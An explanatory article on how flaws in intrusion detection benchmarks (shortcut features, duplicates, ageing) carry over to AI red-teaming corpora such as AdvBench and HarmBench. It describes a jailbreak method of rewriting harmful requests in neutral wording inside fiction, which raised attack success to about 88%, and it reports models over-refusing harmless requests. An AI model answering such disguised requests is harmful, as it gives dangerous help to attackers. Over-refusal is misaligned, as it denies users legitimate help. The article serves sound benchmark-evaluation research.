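# Lessons from the decay of intrusion detection benchmarks for shared AI red-teaming corpora

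## Intrusion detection datasets and red-teaming corpora

A red-teaming corpus is a shared collection of harmful requests, jailbreak prompts, or both. Researchers use it to test large language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) and the safety filters around them. A jailbreak prompt is written to make a model comply with requests that its developer trained it to refuse. The best-known corpora date from 2023 and 2024.

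Network security has used shared collections of attacks for longer than AI red-teaming has. Since 1998, researchers have tested intrusion detection systems, the software that watches a computer or network for attacks, on public recordings of attacks mixed into ordinary traffic. Several of those recordings had faults that made weak detectors look strong, and critics documented the faults in detail, sometimes a decade after the data came out. How far this experience applies to red-teaming corpora depends on how similar the two kinds of collection are.

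### Detectors, flows and two error rates

An intrusion detection system (IDS) raises an alarm when activity looks like an attack. Signature-based systems detect known attack patterns, and anomaly-based systems detect departures from normal behaviour. Many systems analyse flows instead of the full content of the traffic, partly because encryption hides that content. A flow is one network connection summarised as a row of statistics. *Network Intrusion Datasets* (Goldschmidt and Chudá, 2025) describes the usual method, in which software groups packets that share the same source and destination addresses, ports and transport protocol, then records when the connection began, how long it lasted and how many packets and bytes passed. Some datasets have only 10 or 15 of these statistics per flow, and others have more than a hundred.

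A labelled dataset has one more column, which marks each flow as ordinary traffic or an attack. The researcher runs the detector without the labels, then compares its alarms with them. The detection rate is the share of attacks that set off an alarm, and the false alarm rate is the share of ordinary flows that do. If a test set holds 200 attacks and 10,000 ordinary flows, and a detector flags 180 of the attacks and 100 of the ordinary flows, its detection rate is 90% and its false alarm rate is 1%. Neither rate means much alone, since a detector that flags every flow has a detection rate of 100% but also a false alarm rate of 100%.

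In 2009 Tavallaee, Bagheri and colleagues noted in *A Detailed Analysis of the KDD CUP 99 Data Set* that anomaly detectors in the research literature were reaching 98% detection with 1% false alarms, yet few commercial products used such methods. This mismatch led them to examine the data.

### From DARPA 1998 to CSE-CIC-IDS2018

MIT Lincoln Laboratory produced the first standard intrusion detection datasets, with funding from DARPA (the US military's research agency) and the Air Force Research Laboratory. The laboratory's *DARPA Intrusion Detection Data Sets* describes evaluations in 1998 and 1999 that measured each competing system's detections and false alarms. Slides by Lippmann (1999) explain why the traffic was artificial. Real traffic contains private email and passwords. Cleaning it and mixing in attacks looked too difficult, and the mixing would have left artefacts. So the team studied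 four months of data from Hanscom Air Force Base, as well as data from more than 50 other bases, and recreated similar traffic on a private network. According to FKIE-CAD's *DARPA'98 Intrusion Detection Program*, an entry in a German research group's dataset catalogue, scripts produced most of the ordinary activity and people did the more complex tasks.

The 1998 DARPA data cover seven weeks of training traffic and two weeks of test traffic. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *1999 DARPA Intrusion Detection Evaluation Dataset* lists three weeks of training data, two of them free of attacks, and two weeks of test data with 201 instances of about 56 attack types.

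KDD Cup 99 is the 1998 recording reworked for a data-mining competition. UCI KDD Archive's *KDD Cup 1999 Data* (1999) describes the task as building a model that separates bad connections from good ones. The organisers supplied about five million training records, each with 41 features, such as the number of failed logins or of connections to the same machine in the past two seconds, so entrants could build a detector without handling packets. UCI KDD Archive's *Intrusion Detector Learning* adds that the training data contain 24 attack types and that 14 more appear only in the test data, to make the task more realistic.

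Tavallaee and colleagues at the University of New Brunswick created NSL-KDD by selecting records from KDD Cup 99. They removed repeated records and sampled the rest to give difficult ones more weight, which left 125,973 training records and 22,544 test records. They added no new traffic, so a researcher who tested a detector on NSL-KDD in 2015 was still using traffic simulated in 1998.

The same university generated new traffic for ISCX 2012 on a new testbed, where scripts imitated statistical profiles of user behaviour and carried out planned attacks. UNSW then made UNSW-NB15 in a laboratory in Canberra, Australia. A commercial traffic generator, IXIA PerfectStorm, produced both the ordinary traffic and the nine types of attack. According to FKIE-CAD's *UNSW-NB15*, the whole run lasted 31 hours and used fewer than 45 machines.

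The Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity, also at New Brunswick, then reviewed eleven datasets published since 1998. Its *Intrusion detection evaluation dataset (CIC-IDS2017)* calls most of them out of date and unreliable. Sharafaldin, Lashkari and Ghorbani created a replacement, CIC-IDS2017, and described it in *Toward Generating a New Intrusion Detection Dataset and Intrusion Traffic Characterization*. The institute followed it with CSE-CIC-IDS2018, built jointly with the Communications Security Establishment, Canada's signals intelligence agency. FKIE-CAD's *CSE CIC IDS2018* reports that the newer dataset has similar attacks on a much larger scale, with 450 victim machines compared with 14.

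Of these eight datasets, three contain the same 1998 traffic and four come from New Brunswick. All eight record attacks that researchers staged in a testbed. Goldschmidt and Chudá examined 89 public datasets and report that most public data in the field come from such testbeds.

### AdvBench and its descendants

Red-teaming corpora are younger than intrusion detection datasets and borrow from each other more loosely. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023) introduced a new attack method and AdvBench, a benchmark for measuring it. AdvBench's harmful requests cover threats, misinformation, discrimination, cybercrime and dangerous advice. Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024) report in *SORRY-Bench* that an uncensored version of Vicuna, an open chat model, generated the requests. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) count 520 of them in *A StrongREJECT for Empty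 Jailbreaks*.

Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) followed with *HarmBench* in February 2024. They had GPT-4 summarise the usage policies of four AI companies, then used the summary as a guide to write 510 harmful behaviours by hand. Two hundred are plain requests modelled on AdvBench and the 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge (TDC). The others ask for copyrighted text, or come with a background document or an image.

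Three later corpora took items from these two:

- StrongREJECT has 313 prompts. Souly and colleagues wrote 70% of them and took 10% from AdvBench and 10% from DAN, a collection named after a well-known jailbreak. They kept only prompts that the latest models of the major providers refused.
- JailbreakBench has 100 behaviours. Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024), in *JailbreakBench*, took 18% from AdvBench and 27% from TDC and HarmBench, and wrote the rest.
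- SORRY-Bench has 440 requests, ten for each of 44 topics. Xie and colleagues gave nine collectors a bank of 3,656 items from ten earlier datasets, AdvBench, HarmBench and StrongREJECT among them, and asked them to adapt what they could and write what was missing.

*Intent Laundering* (Golchin and Wetter, 2026) treats AdvBench and HarmBench as seed data for the field, but later corpora take only some of their prompts from earlier ones. Xie and colleagues found that 26 of their 440 requests were identical to an earlier item, and that 75 shared more than 80% of their words with one. A bad record in KDD Cup 99 could pass straight into NSL-KDD, whereas bad prompts in AdvBench can affect at most a tenth of StrongREJECT. The general idea of what a harmful request looks like probably spreads further than individual prompts do, and percentages of copied items don't measure that.

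Other collections come from people trying to break models. Ganguli and colleagues published 38,961 crowd-sourced conversations between a red team and language models, according to Souly and colleagues. Users also shared jailbreak templates on the site Jailbreak Chat, and JailbreakBench includes the site's most popular one. The origins of such collections need careful checking. The DAN collection is known for jailbreaks that users shared online, but its 390 forbidden questions, the part that StrongREJECT drew on, came at least partly from GPT-4.

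### Three uses, and the attack success rate

Researchers put these corpora to three uses, and a corpus that suits one of them may not suit another.

One use of a red-teaming corpus is to test whether a model refuses harmful requests. The tester submits the requests and counts how many the model answers. On SORRY-Bench, Claude 2.1 fulfilled about 5% of the requests and an early Mistral model about 90%.

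Another is to compare attack methods. Here the requests and the models stay fixed and the jailbreaks vary; Mazeika and colleagues ran 18 methods against 33 models and defences. The usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of test prompts to which a model gives a response judged harmful. In their notation, for a harmful behaviour *y*, an attack method *g* and a model *f*,

$$\mathrm{ASR}(y,g,f)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c\big(f_T(x_i),\,y\big)$$

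The attack method generates the test prompts $x_1,\dots,x_N$. The model answers each with up to *T* tokens (word fragments). A judge *c*, which may be a person, a rule or another model, returns 1 if the answer exhibits the behaviour being tested and 0 if it doesn't. A developer wants the share of answers scored 1 to be low, and the inventor of an attack wants it to be high.

Earlier papers applied this formula in at least nine different evaluation set-ups, according to Mazeika and colleagues. The choice of *T* alone could change the ASR by up to 30% with the simple text-matching judges that some of those papers used. Mazeika and colleagues fixed *T* at 512. JailbreakBench uses a different judge and sets *T* to 150 by default, so its ASRs are not comparable with theirs.

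The remaining use is to train and test guardrail models, separate classifiers that label prompts or responses as safe or unsafe. Developers train them on large sets of labelled examples and test them on others. Guardrail models are the closest equivalent to intrusion detectors, and the same two rates apply directly. Chao and colleagues had several classifiers label 300 prompt-response pairs, some harmful and some benign. Llama Guard, an early guardrail model from Meta, missed 61% of the harmful cases and wrongly flagged 9% of the benign ones. Its successor missed 11% and wrongly flagged 13%.

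The translation is rougher for a model's own refusals. If a refusal counts as an alarm, the ASR is the share of missed attacks, and 100% minus the ASR is only roughly the detection rate, since a model can fail to refuse and still produce nothing useful. The false alarm rate becomes the share of harmless requests that the model refuses, so measuring it requires a set of harmless requests. Of the five corpora above, only JailbreakBench includes one, with a harmless counterpart for each of its 100 harmful behaviours. Vicuna refused 9% of these counterparts and Meta's Llama 2 refused more than 60%, which makes Llama 2's low ASRs look less impressive. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score on their own benchmark.

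### How far the comparison goes

| | Intrusion detection | Red-teaming |
|---|---|---|
| Test item | Traffic, usually a flow | Prompt |
| System under test | Detector | Language model or guardrail model |
| Right reaction to an attack | Alarm | Refusal, or the label "unsafe" |
| Missed attack | Attack without an alarm | Harmful answer, or the label "safe" |
| Error on harmless input | False alarm | Refusal of a harmless request, or a wrong "unsafe" label |
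| Source of the correct answer | Label, often from the time and addresses of the staged attack | Label on the prompt, plus a judge's verdict on the response |

Two differences matter throughout. The first is that a language model can be trained on the test items. Many intrusion detectors also learn from data, but researchers choose which rows to train them on. Language models learn from text gathered across the web, so a published prompt can end up in the training data by accident. Developers may also add it deliberately. Chao and colleagues call training on known jailbreaks a promising way to make models safer, and expect their repository to help with it. That may well be right, but the repository then becomes a less useful test of the models trained on it. Mazeika and colleagues forbid tuning on HarmBench's test items or on anything with the same meaning. This rule restrains people who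 submit results in good faith, but it doesn't prevent developers from collecting the test items by accident.

The second difference is that publishing red-teaming items can itself help attackers. Lincoln Laboratory put a list of every attack in the 1999 test data online, along with a database of attack descriptions. Unlike a row of flow statistics, a working jailbreak can be copied and used directly as an attack. Plain harmful requests are less sensitive because anyone can write one, but the answers to them can be more sensitive.

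The makers of the corpora differ on how much to release. Xie and colleagues restrict access to their requests and their file of model responses. Souly and colleagues chose questions that a person with internet access could answer well in an hour or less, so that publishing a model's answers would add little to what people can already find. Chao and colleagues released their jailbreak prompts openly after showing them to leading AI companies, on the grounds that most of the attack code was already public. They also note that nobody else can reproduce the results when researchers withhold their prompts.

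### Three forms of benchmark decay

Benchmark decay occurs when a benchmark's scores lose their meaning. It takes three forms: the dataset was flawed from the start, it has aged, or the systems it tests have learned it.

Networks and attacks change while a recorded dataset stays the same, so the dataset resembles current traffic less and less as it ages. Goldschmidt and Chudá point out that this conflicts with the need for unchanging data to compare systems fairly. Collections of harmful requests age as well. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* already acknowledged that AdvBench might need adjusting as developers changed what their models should refuse.

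It is harder to tell from outside when a model has learned a benchmark, because the attack success rate falls whether the model has memorised the test or become safer. Leaked test data is a familiar complaint about language model benchmarks in general. *A Survey on Large Language Model Benchmarks* (Ni, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 283 of them and listed the resulting inflated scores among the main problems. In 2024, Xie and colleagues were unsure whether leaks would become as serious a problem for safety benchmarks, and suggested a private set of test items as a precaution.

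"Decay" is a slightly misleading word for a dataset that was flawed from the start, because the data stay the same while people discover the faults. Many of the famous faults in intrusion detection data were there from the beginning. KDD Cup 99 had its repeated records in 1999, but Tavallaee and colleagues didn't publish their count of them until ten years later. The DARPA traffic contained traces of the simulation from the day the scripts generated it. AdvBench's critics were quicker, and Souly and colleagues were complaining of repetitive prompts within a year of its release, perhaps because anyone can read a prompt, while a network flow is a row of numbers.

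These forms of decay need different repairs. Adding new attacks does not correct wrong labels, and keeping the test items hidden does not bring old ones up to date. When attacks from a corpus rarely succeed, there are therefore several possible explanations, including that the attacks were easy to recognise for reasons unrelated to the harm they would do.

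## Superficial features that make test attacks easy to spot

The denial-of-service attacks in CIC-IDS2017 try to overwhelm a web server with requests. Flood (2025), in *Enhancing Trust in NIDS*, a doctoral thesis on intrusion detection data, found that they all targeted the server's default page, so the server sent back nearly the same amount of data each time. In 97% of the attack flows, that amount was within about 1% of 11,595 bytes, and no ordinary flow matched it. A detector that checked only the size of the reply would catch almost all of these attacks without a false alarm, but it would miss the same attack on a different page.

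Superficial features are shortcuts that separate attacks from ordinary use in a dataset but have no necessary link to real attacks.

### Why a held-out test misses shortcuts

A dataset needs both attacks and ordinary traffic, and its makers usually produce the two separately. For example, an attack tool might run on one machine while scripts on other machines imitate office workers. Each process leaves traces, such as the operating system of the sending machine, the page it requests or the time of day, so these traces correlate with the labels. A detector trained on the data relies on whatever best separates the two groups, whether or not that difference matters outside the dataset. It often relies on an incidental trace, because a trace can stay constant while the attacks vary.

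Researchers usually check a detector by splitting the data at random, training on one part and testing on the other. This exposes a detector that has merely memorised individual flows. It can't expose a shortcut, because both parts come from the same two processes. Write *S* = 1 for a flow that has the trace. Then in both parts

$$P(S=1\mid \text{attack})\approx 1,\qquad P(S=1\mid \text{ordinary})\approx 0,$$

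and a detector that raises an alarm whenever *S* = 1 does as well on the test as it did in training. On a real network both probabilities may be quite different, and nothing in the dataset gives their values.

Shortcuts also make complex methods look justified. LUCID, a detector for denial-of-service attacks, feeds a neural network 100 values per flow. Flood matched its 99.7% accuracy on CIC-IDS2017 with three values and a random forest, a much simpler standard method. LUCID may still be the better detector on real traffic, but this dataset can't show whether it is.

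### A one-byte detector on the DARPA data

In the best-known demonstration, *An Analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratory Evaluation Data*, Mahoney and Chan (2003) built a detector so crude that it "could not possibly work". It checks only packets that open an incoming connection, and reads a single byte (a number from 0 to 255) in each. It records which values occur in attack-free training traffic, then raises an alarm during testing when a new value appears.

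Promising bytes were chosen using the first two weeks of the data, and the detector was then run on the test weeks. The best version, which checked the third byte of the sender's address, detected 79 of 177 attacks (45%) with 43 false alarms. In the original 1999 evaluation, the top four of 18 systems detected between 40% and 55% of the attacks they were designed to detect, with up to 100 false alarms allowed.

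Mahoney and Chan then mixed in an equal number of hours of real traffic from a university department's server. The same detector now found no attacks. The simulated training traffic came from only 29 remote addresses, so a new address usually meant an attack. The real traffic came from 24,924, and 45% of those appeared only once. A public web server gets new visitors all the time, so a new address there doesn't indicate an attack.

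Another shortcut was the time-to-live value, a counter in every packet that the sending computer sets and each router lowers by one. Attack packets in the DARPA data tended to have a value one lower than the background traffic. Mahoney and Chan believe this is because Lincoln Laboratory generated attacks and background on different physical machines, even where both used the same address. A detector that checked only this value found 24 attacks with four false alarms before the mixing, and five attacks with 43 false alarms after it.

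They also retested five serious anomaly detectors, four of which they had developed themselves. All five detected far fewer attacks on the mixed traffic, and LERAD, one of their own, fell from 87 detections to 30. The share of detections that they judged to make sense, given how the attack worked, rose for all five detectors, and LERAD's share rose from 56% to 83%.

This is good evidence, with some limits. The real traffic came from a single server, and Mahoney and Chan admit that their rules for a sensible detection are somewhat subjective. Mixing in real traffic also made the task harder, since LERAD's sensible detections fell too, from 49 to 25, so the drop in detections overstates how much the detectors relied on shortcuts. These limits do less to explain the result for the one-byte detector. Brown, Cowperthwaite and colleagues (2009), in *Analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratory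 IDS Evaluation Data with NetADHICT*, later found with a different tool that many of the artefacts in this data, such as the lack of damaged packets, are easy to extract.

### Time-to-live values and timestamps in newer data

UNSW-NB15, released twelve years after Mahoney and Chan's report, also has a time-to-live problem. Flood found that two features, the protocol and the time-to-live value, are enough to separate attacks from ordinary traffic with 98% accuracy. Operating systems start the time-to-live value at different numbers, so it partly identifies the system. In at least one large attack class, the machines under attack ran a different mix of operating systems from the machines that received ordinary traffic.

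D'hooge, Verkerken and colleagues independently reached a similar result in *Castles Built on Sand*. On 17 security datasets, they tested how well a single comparison on one feature, such as "is this value above 60?", could detect attacks. They scored each comparison by AUROC, the probability that a random attack gets a higher score than a random ordinary flow, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On UNSW-NB15, the two best features both involved time-to-live and scored above 0.85. After they removed such features, the best remaining one scored 0.78.

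D'hooge and colleagues praise UNSW-NB15 for its fixed test set, which contains attacks absent from the training set and is therefore a stricter check than a random split. This design did not remove the time-to-live shortcut, presumably because both sets came from the same testbed. To expose this kind of fault, a test set needs to come from a different source as well as contain different attacks.

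The shortcut also distorts research on evading detectors. AJSMA is a published method for altering attack flows so that a detector misses them. On UNSW-NB15, its average success rate was 79% when attacks were transferred from one neural network to another, and 17% against decision trees. Flood gave the attack flows the protocol and time-to-live values of ordinary traffic, and this fooled every model tested. Flood could not reproduce the original set-up exactly, but a dataset can't rank evasion methods if such a trivial change fools every model. Red-teaming researchers likewise use their corpora to compare jailbreaks.

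A timestamp can be a shortcut too. In CSE-CIC-IDS2018, each attack took place within a short period. CADE is a method for noticing traffic unlike anything in its training data, and its developers tested it on this dataset without removing the time of each flow. They trained it on ordinary traffic and two types of attack, then checked whether it noticed a third. Flood and a colleague, Gints Engelen, reran the experiment with and without the timestamp, on the original data and on a version that other researchers had corrected. The scores are F1, which combines precision *P* (the share of alarms that are right) with the detection rate *R*:

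$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

| Unseen attack | Original data, with timestamp | Original data, without | Corrected data, with timestamp | Corrected data, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSH brute force (password guessing) | 0.8687 | 0.1214 | 0.4968 | 0.0 |
| DoS Hulk (denial of service) | 0.9997 | 0.7614 | 0.9988 | 0.9987 |
| Infiltration | 0.9999 | 0.0537 | 0.9929 | 0.9964 |

On the original data, removing the timestamp cut CADE's score for Infiltration from 0.9999 to 0.0537. On the corrected data, CADE scored 0.9964 without the timestamp, so it could detect the attack from other features. The most likely explanation is that the original Infiltration class contained many mislabelled flows, and that the timestamp let CADE match the wrong labels. The outcome was the reverse for password guessing, where CADE detected nothing on the corrected data without the timestamp.

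Flood writes that performance falls severely in every set-up except the original. The table supports this for password guessing, but not for the other two attacks on the corrected data. The safer conclusion is that researchers can't tell a shortcut from a labelling error by removing a suspicious feature from faulty data, so they have to correct the labels first.

### The one-feature test

Flood also devised a quick check for shortcuts. For each class of attack *C*, take one feature at a time, train a random forest to separate the attack from the background using that feature alone, and keep the best score:

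$$\mathrm{HDF}_C=\max_i F_1(F_i)$$

Here $F_i$ is the *i*-th feature, and HDF stands for "highly dependent feature". A score near 1 means a single column of the dataset is enough to find the attack. On CSE-CIC-IDS2018, ten of the fourteen attack classes scored 0.99 or higher. Flood ran the same check on twelve anomaly detection datasets from outside network security, most made from real data, and only one scored above 0.95.

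A high score is a reason to examine the feature but does not prove a fault, because some attacks do have one telltale sign. A feature that reflects the attack should still work when someone carries out the same attack elsewhere. For DoS Hulk in CSE-CIC-IDS2018, one feature that gave a near-perfect score was the initial window size, the amount of data the sender is ready to receive. The same attack occurs in CIC-IDS2017, but the forest built on that feature identified none of the attack flows there. The window size evidently had more to do with the testbed than with the attack.

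F1 also depends on how common attacks are in the data. If attacks make up a share *p* of the flows, a detector that flags everything has a detection rate of 1 and a precision of *p*, so its F1 is 2*p*/(1 + *p*). This baseline is 0.67 when half the flows are attacks and 0.95 when 90% are. An F1 score is impressive only if it is well above the baseline for its dataset.

A low score doesn't mean a dataset has no shortcuts either, since two features together may identify attacks that neither identifies alone. Finally, the test shows that a shortcut exists, but not whether a given detector uses it. Finding that out requires an experiment that changes the shortcut while keeping the attack the same.

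### Alarming wording in AdvBench and HarmBench

Harmful requests and ordinary prompts are also produced differently. People write ordinary prompts because they want something, whereas a chat model generated AdvBench's requests and researchers wrote HarmBench's by working from company usage policies. Anyone who sets out to write a clearly harmful request will probably write one that sounds harmful.

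Golchin and Wetter combined AdvBench with the 200 plain requests in HarmBench and plotted the 40 most frequent words, two-word phrases and three-word phrases, leaving out common words and instructions such as "write". Openly alarming expressions dominated. Some, such as "steal", have a negative meaning almost anywhere, while others, such as "step-by-step instructions", sound suspicious only in a harmful request. Golchin and Wetter argue that even unskilled attackers rarely incriminate themselves this way. That is plausible, but they did not compare the corpora with real malicious prompts.

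Alarming words are also a less clear-cut shortcut than a time-to-live value. A request for help with stealing is harmful because of the stealing, so a model that reacts to the word "stealing" is reacting partly to the content. "Step-by-step" is closer to a true shortcut because people ask for step-by-step help with nearly everything.

Golchin and Wetter then tested the effect of removing the alarming wording. After dropping near-duplicates, they kept 207 requests from AdvBench and 200 from HarmBench. They had GPT-5.1 rewrite each request in neutral language and move it from the real world to a fictional setting, with instructions to keep the original aim and details. Ten models, from GPT-4o (2024) to GLM 5.1 (2026), answered both versions. GPT-5.1 also judged the answers, counting a rewritten request as a success only if the answer was both unsafe and usable in the real world.

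With the original requests, the attack success rate averaged 3.86% on AdvBench and 10.55% on HarmBench. After rewriting, it averaged 87.54% and 79.10%, and was at least 70% for every model on both corpora. On StrongREJECT, which Golchin and Wetter had not used to design the rewriting, the average rose from 3.54% to 88.06%. They conclude that refusals depend largely on alarming wording, and that the corpora make models look safer than they are.

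### Other explanations for the rise

The striking rise in ASR does not directly show that the corpus is unrealistic, because the rewriting is itself an attack. Golchin and Wetter present it as one, and ASRs reached 90% to 100% when they let GPT-5.1 revise its failed attempts. Moving a harmful request into fiction is a familiar way to jailbreak a model. Any successful jailbreak will raise the ASR above its level for plain requests, so by the same reasoning every successful jailbreak would prove the corpus unrealistic. HarmBench was intended for comparing jailbreaks, with the plain requests as a baseline.

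The rewriting may also change the request. A question about a fictional world has more innocent readings, and a model that answers it might still refuse the original. To guard against this, Golchin and Wetter gave the judge the original harmful aim and told it to rate an answer as safer if the rewritten request had lost that aim. But the judge could also allow for reasonable adjustments in carrying fictional details over to the real world. Their reported human check covered 100 answers and did not test whether rewriting had changed what was being requested.

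The model that rewrote the requests also judged the answers, and it judged answers to the original requests under different instructions. In the human check, it agreed with the majority of three experts on safety in 90% of cases, more often than the experts agreed with each other (82%). However, most of the sampled answers fell into the same category, which makes high agreement easier to reach. Even so, judging errors on this scale are unlikely to account for a rise of more than 80 percentage points on AdvBench. The models almost certainly gave many more harmful answers, but it is unclear which part of the rewriting caused the increase.

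The experiment changed the wording and the setting together, so it fills only two of the four cells that an answer requires. For AdvBench:

| | Real-world setting | Fictional setting |
|---|---|---|
| Alarming wording | 3.86% | no result |
| Neutral wording | no result | 87.54% |

A control would test all four combinations of wording and setting, give the judge the same instructions each time, and have people check that each version still asks for the same thing. If neutral wording in a real-world setting pushed the ASR close to 88%, the models would be reacting to alarming wording. If the ASR stayed near 4% until the setting became fictional, the experiment would mostly have measured a weakness to fiction. A result between these two seems most likely.

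Mahoney and Chan avoided much of this difficulty by changing the ordinary traffic and leaving the attacks alone, so nobody could object that they had disguised the attacks. The equivalent for prompts would be to add alarming wording to harmless requests and compare how often models refuse them with how often they refuse the same requests in neutral language. If models refuse the alarming versions much more often, the wording itself causes refusals. Llama 2 refused many of JailbreakBench's harmless requests, which hints at a similar effect, but those requests share topics as well as words with the harmful ones.

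For now, the experiment is strong evidence that a developer can infer little about the ASR on disguised requests from a low ASR on plain ones. It is much weaker evidence about how much of the low ASR is due to alarming wording.

### A one-feature test for prompts

Flood's test could be adapted to measure how easily attacks can be spotted from their wording, without any rewriting or a judge. It would need ordinary, harmless requests on the same topics as the corpus. Otherwise, it would mainly detect differences in topic, such as weapons versus recipes. JailbreakBench already pairs harmful requests with harmless ones, so it would be a convenient place to start, although it is small.

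The simplest test for such features flags every prompt that contains a given word. If a word occurs in 60 of 100 harmful requests and 5 of 100 harmless ones, flagging it gives a precision of 60/65, a detection rate of 60/100, and an F1 of 0.73, only a little above the 0.67 from flagging everything. With thousands of words to choose from, one will separate harmful from harmless prompts well in a small corpus by luck, so the tester should pick the best word on half of the prompts and score it on the other half.

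A fuller test would count how often each word appears in each prompt and train a simple classifier on the counts. The tester should then evaluate the classifier on topics and sources absent from its training data, for the same reason that random splits were useless on network traffic. If a classifier trained on AdvBench could still identify the harmful requests in another corpus, the two corpora would share a recognisable style.

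Harmful and harmless requests on the same topic ask for different things, so some of their words should differ, and the classifier should do better than chance even on a corpus without shortcuts. The tester would therefore have to check which words the classifier relies on. Names of crimes may reflect a real difference in content, but if the classifier relies mostly on "tutorial" or "step-by-step", the corpus has a shortcut. The score is also a useful baseline for guardrail models, because if a model does no better than word counts on a corpus, its results on that corpus don't show that it recognises anything deeper than vocabulary.

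Intrusion detection researchers have tried two remedies that also apply to red-teaming corpora. The first is to make attacks resemble the background traffic. *On generating network traffic datasets with synthetic attacks for intrusion detection* (Garcia Cordero, Vasilomanolakis et al., 2018) describes a tool that measures properties of real background traffic, such as its time-to-live values, and copies them into the attacks it inserts. For prompts, this would mean writing harmful requests in the style of ordinary users. The second is to combine sources. When D'hooge and colleagues pooled attacks from several datasets and removed known shortcuts, the AUROC of the best single comparison for distributed denial of service, a common attack type, fell from 0.998 to 0.728. Pooling would help less with red-teaming corpora that borrow from one another, since they may share the same style.

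## Near-duplicate attacks and the real size of a test set

AdvBench contains 24 requests for bomb-making instructions, according to *Exploring Jailbreak Attacks on LLMs through Intent Concealment and Diversion* (2025). A model that answered only those 24 would have an ASR of 24/520, or 4.6%, the same as a model with a much broader weakness that answered 24 unrelated requests.

Near-duplicates are items so similar that each extra one tests almost nothing new. They pull the score towards whatever the corpus repeats. They also make the result look more certain than it is, because the usual error estimates count every item as independent evidence.

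### Repeated records in KDD Cup 99

Tavallaee and colleagues deleted every exact repeat from KDD Cup 99 and counted what was left:

| | Original records | Distinct records | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training set, attacks | 3,925,650 | 262,178 | 93% |
| Training set, ordinary | 972,781 | 812,814 | 16% |
| Test set, attacks | 250,436 | 29,378 | 88% |
| Test set, ordinary | 60,591 | 47,911 | 21% |

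78% of the training records and 75% of the test records were repeats. Most of the repeats were attacks, because some attacks work by sending huge volumes of traffic. Two such attacks, smurf and neptune, made up over 71% of the test set.

The repeated records made a high score less meaningful. A detector that flagged every record as an attack would correctly classify about 81% of the original test records but only 38% of the distinct ones. Repeats in the training data also biased detectors towards the most frequent attacks and away from rarer ones that usually do more harm, such as those in which an ordinary user gains full control of a machine.

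Repeated records can also lower a score. Tavallaee and colleagues tested seven standard methods. One of them, a support vector machine, reached only 65% accuracy on the original test set, largely because it misclassified one record that appears many times. It was the only method that scored higher on NSL-KDD, where that record appears once.

Most of the distinct records were easy too, so repetition was not the main reason the test was easy. Tavallaee and colleagues trained each of the seven methods three times, and all 21 resulting classifiers correctly labelled the same 87% of the original test records and the same 83% of the distinct ones. They therefore also thinned out the easy records. NSL-KDD's test set keeps 10,694 of the 64,468 distinct records that all 21 classifiers got right, and 585 of the 589 that at most five got right. Their deduplication removed only exact repeats, so two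 records that differ in a single value can both remain.

Newer datasets have the same problem. *Beyond Detection Accuracy* (2026) examined 46.8 million rows of attack data from internet-connected devices and found that 54.8% were exact duplicates. A random split can put copies of the same row in both the training and test data, so a detector can score well by memorizing rows. *When Simple Model Just Works* (2025) found that a simple baseline tended to do better on network traffic datasets with more redundant flows.

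Some of this repetition is natural, since encrypted flows look much the same to a detector that uses only packet metadata. If a dataset repeated each flow as often as a real network does, weighting the score by frequency would be reasonable. But in a testbed, the frequency of an attack mostly depends on how long someone left the attack tool running.

### Thousands of flows from one attack

Deleting exact repeats doesn't help when the remaining flows differ only trivially. The web server attacks in CIC-IDS2017 all requested the same page, so Flood's simple model matched LUCID's 99.7% accuracy using just three values from the first ten packets of each flow: the total packet size, the total size of the TCP data and the duration. The two models' detection rates differed by 0.03 percentage points.

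Most of the remaining errors were connections that had failed to open properly. After Flood removed these, the simple model classified every flow correctly. A larger sample of the same attack would not improve the test, because it would still not show how either model handles a different page.

Flood also devised a measure of how little an attack class varies. It first sorts the flows into clusters using *k*-means, a standard method for grouping nearby points. It then draws random pairs from each cluster and calculates their cosine similarity, which is 1 when two flows have the same features in the same proportions. The score is the average similarity, weighted by cluster size:

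$$\mathrm{PDD}_C=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{|C_i|}{|C|}\left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\cos(a_{ij},b_{ij})\right)$$

PDD stands for "poor data diversity". Class *C* has *N* clusters, $C_i$ is the *i*-th cluster, and $a_{ij}$ and $b_{ij}$ are the two flows in its *j*-th pair. *M* is the number of pairs per cluster, and about 100 are enough for a stable score. The formula printed in the thesis also divides by *N*, but this fits neither Flood's description nor the reported scores.

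A score near 1 means that flows within each cluster are almost identical. DoS Hulk, one of the web server attacks in CIC-IDS2017, scored 0.98. Flood then generated new denial-of-service traffic with 60 combinations of page size and attacker bandwidth, and that traffic scored 0.89. The twelve comparison datasets from outside network security scored between 0.53 and 0.98, so a high score alone doesn't identify a bad dataset.

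The measure compares flows only within clusters, so an attack class with many tight but very different clusters would score close to 1 despite being varied. To judge the real size of a test set, a researcher also needs to know how many distinct clusters it contains.

### Similar requests in AdvBench and HarmBench

Near-duplicate prompts often differ by a few words, so searching for exact copies misses them. Golchin and Wetter instead used embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. They calculated the cosine similarity of every pair of prompts in a corpus and counted a prompt as duplicated if its similarity to at least one other prompt reached a chosen threshold. For comparison, they did the same with random samples of the same size from GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems.

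At a similarity threshold of 0.85, only about 11% of AdvBench's 520 prompts were unique, compared with nearly 94% of the maths problems. Over 45% of AdvBench was duplicated at 0.95, and over 11% at 0.99. HarmBench's 200 plain requests were much more varied, with 16% duplicated at 0.85, compared with 3.5% of the maths problems.

AdvBench has more than the 57 different requests that the 11% figure might suggest, because each group of duplicates adds one. Golchin and Wetter's rewriting experiment used the 207 AdvBench requests that remained after they set the threshold at 0.9 and kept one prompt from each group.

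The number of duplicates depends heavily on the similarity threshold. Golchin and Wetter found that 16% of the 200 HarmBench requests were duplicates at a threshold of 0.85, and none were at 0.9. They acknowledge that there is no agreed threshold, which is why they included the maths problems.

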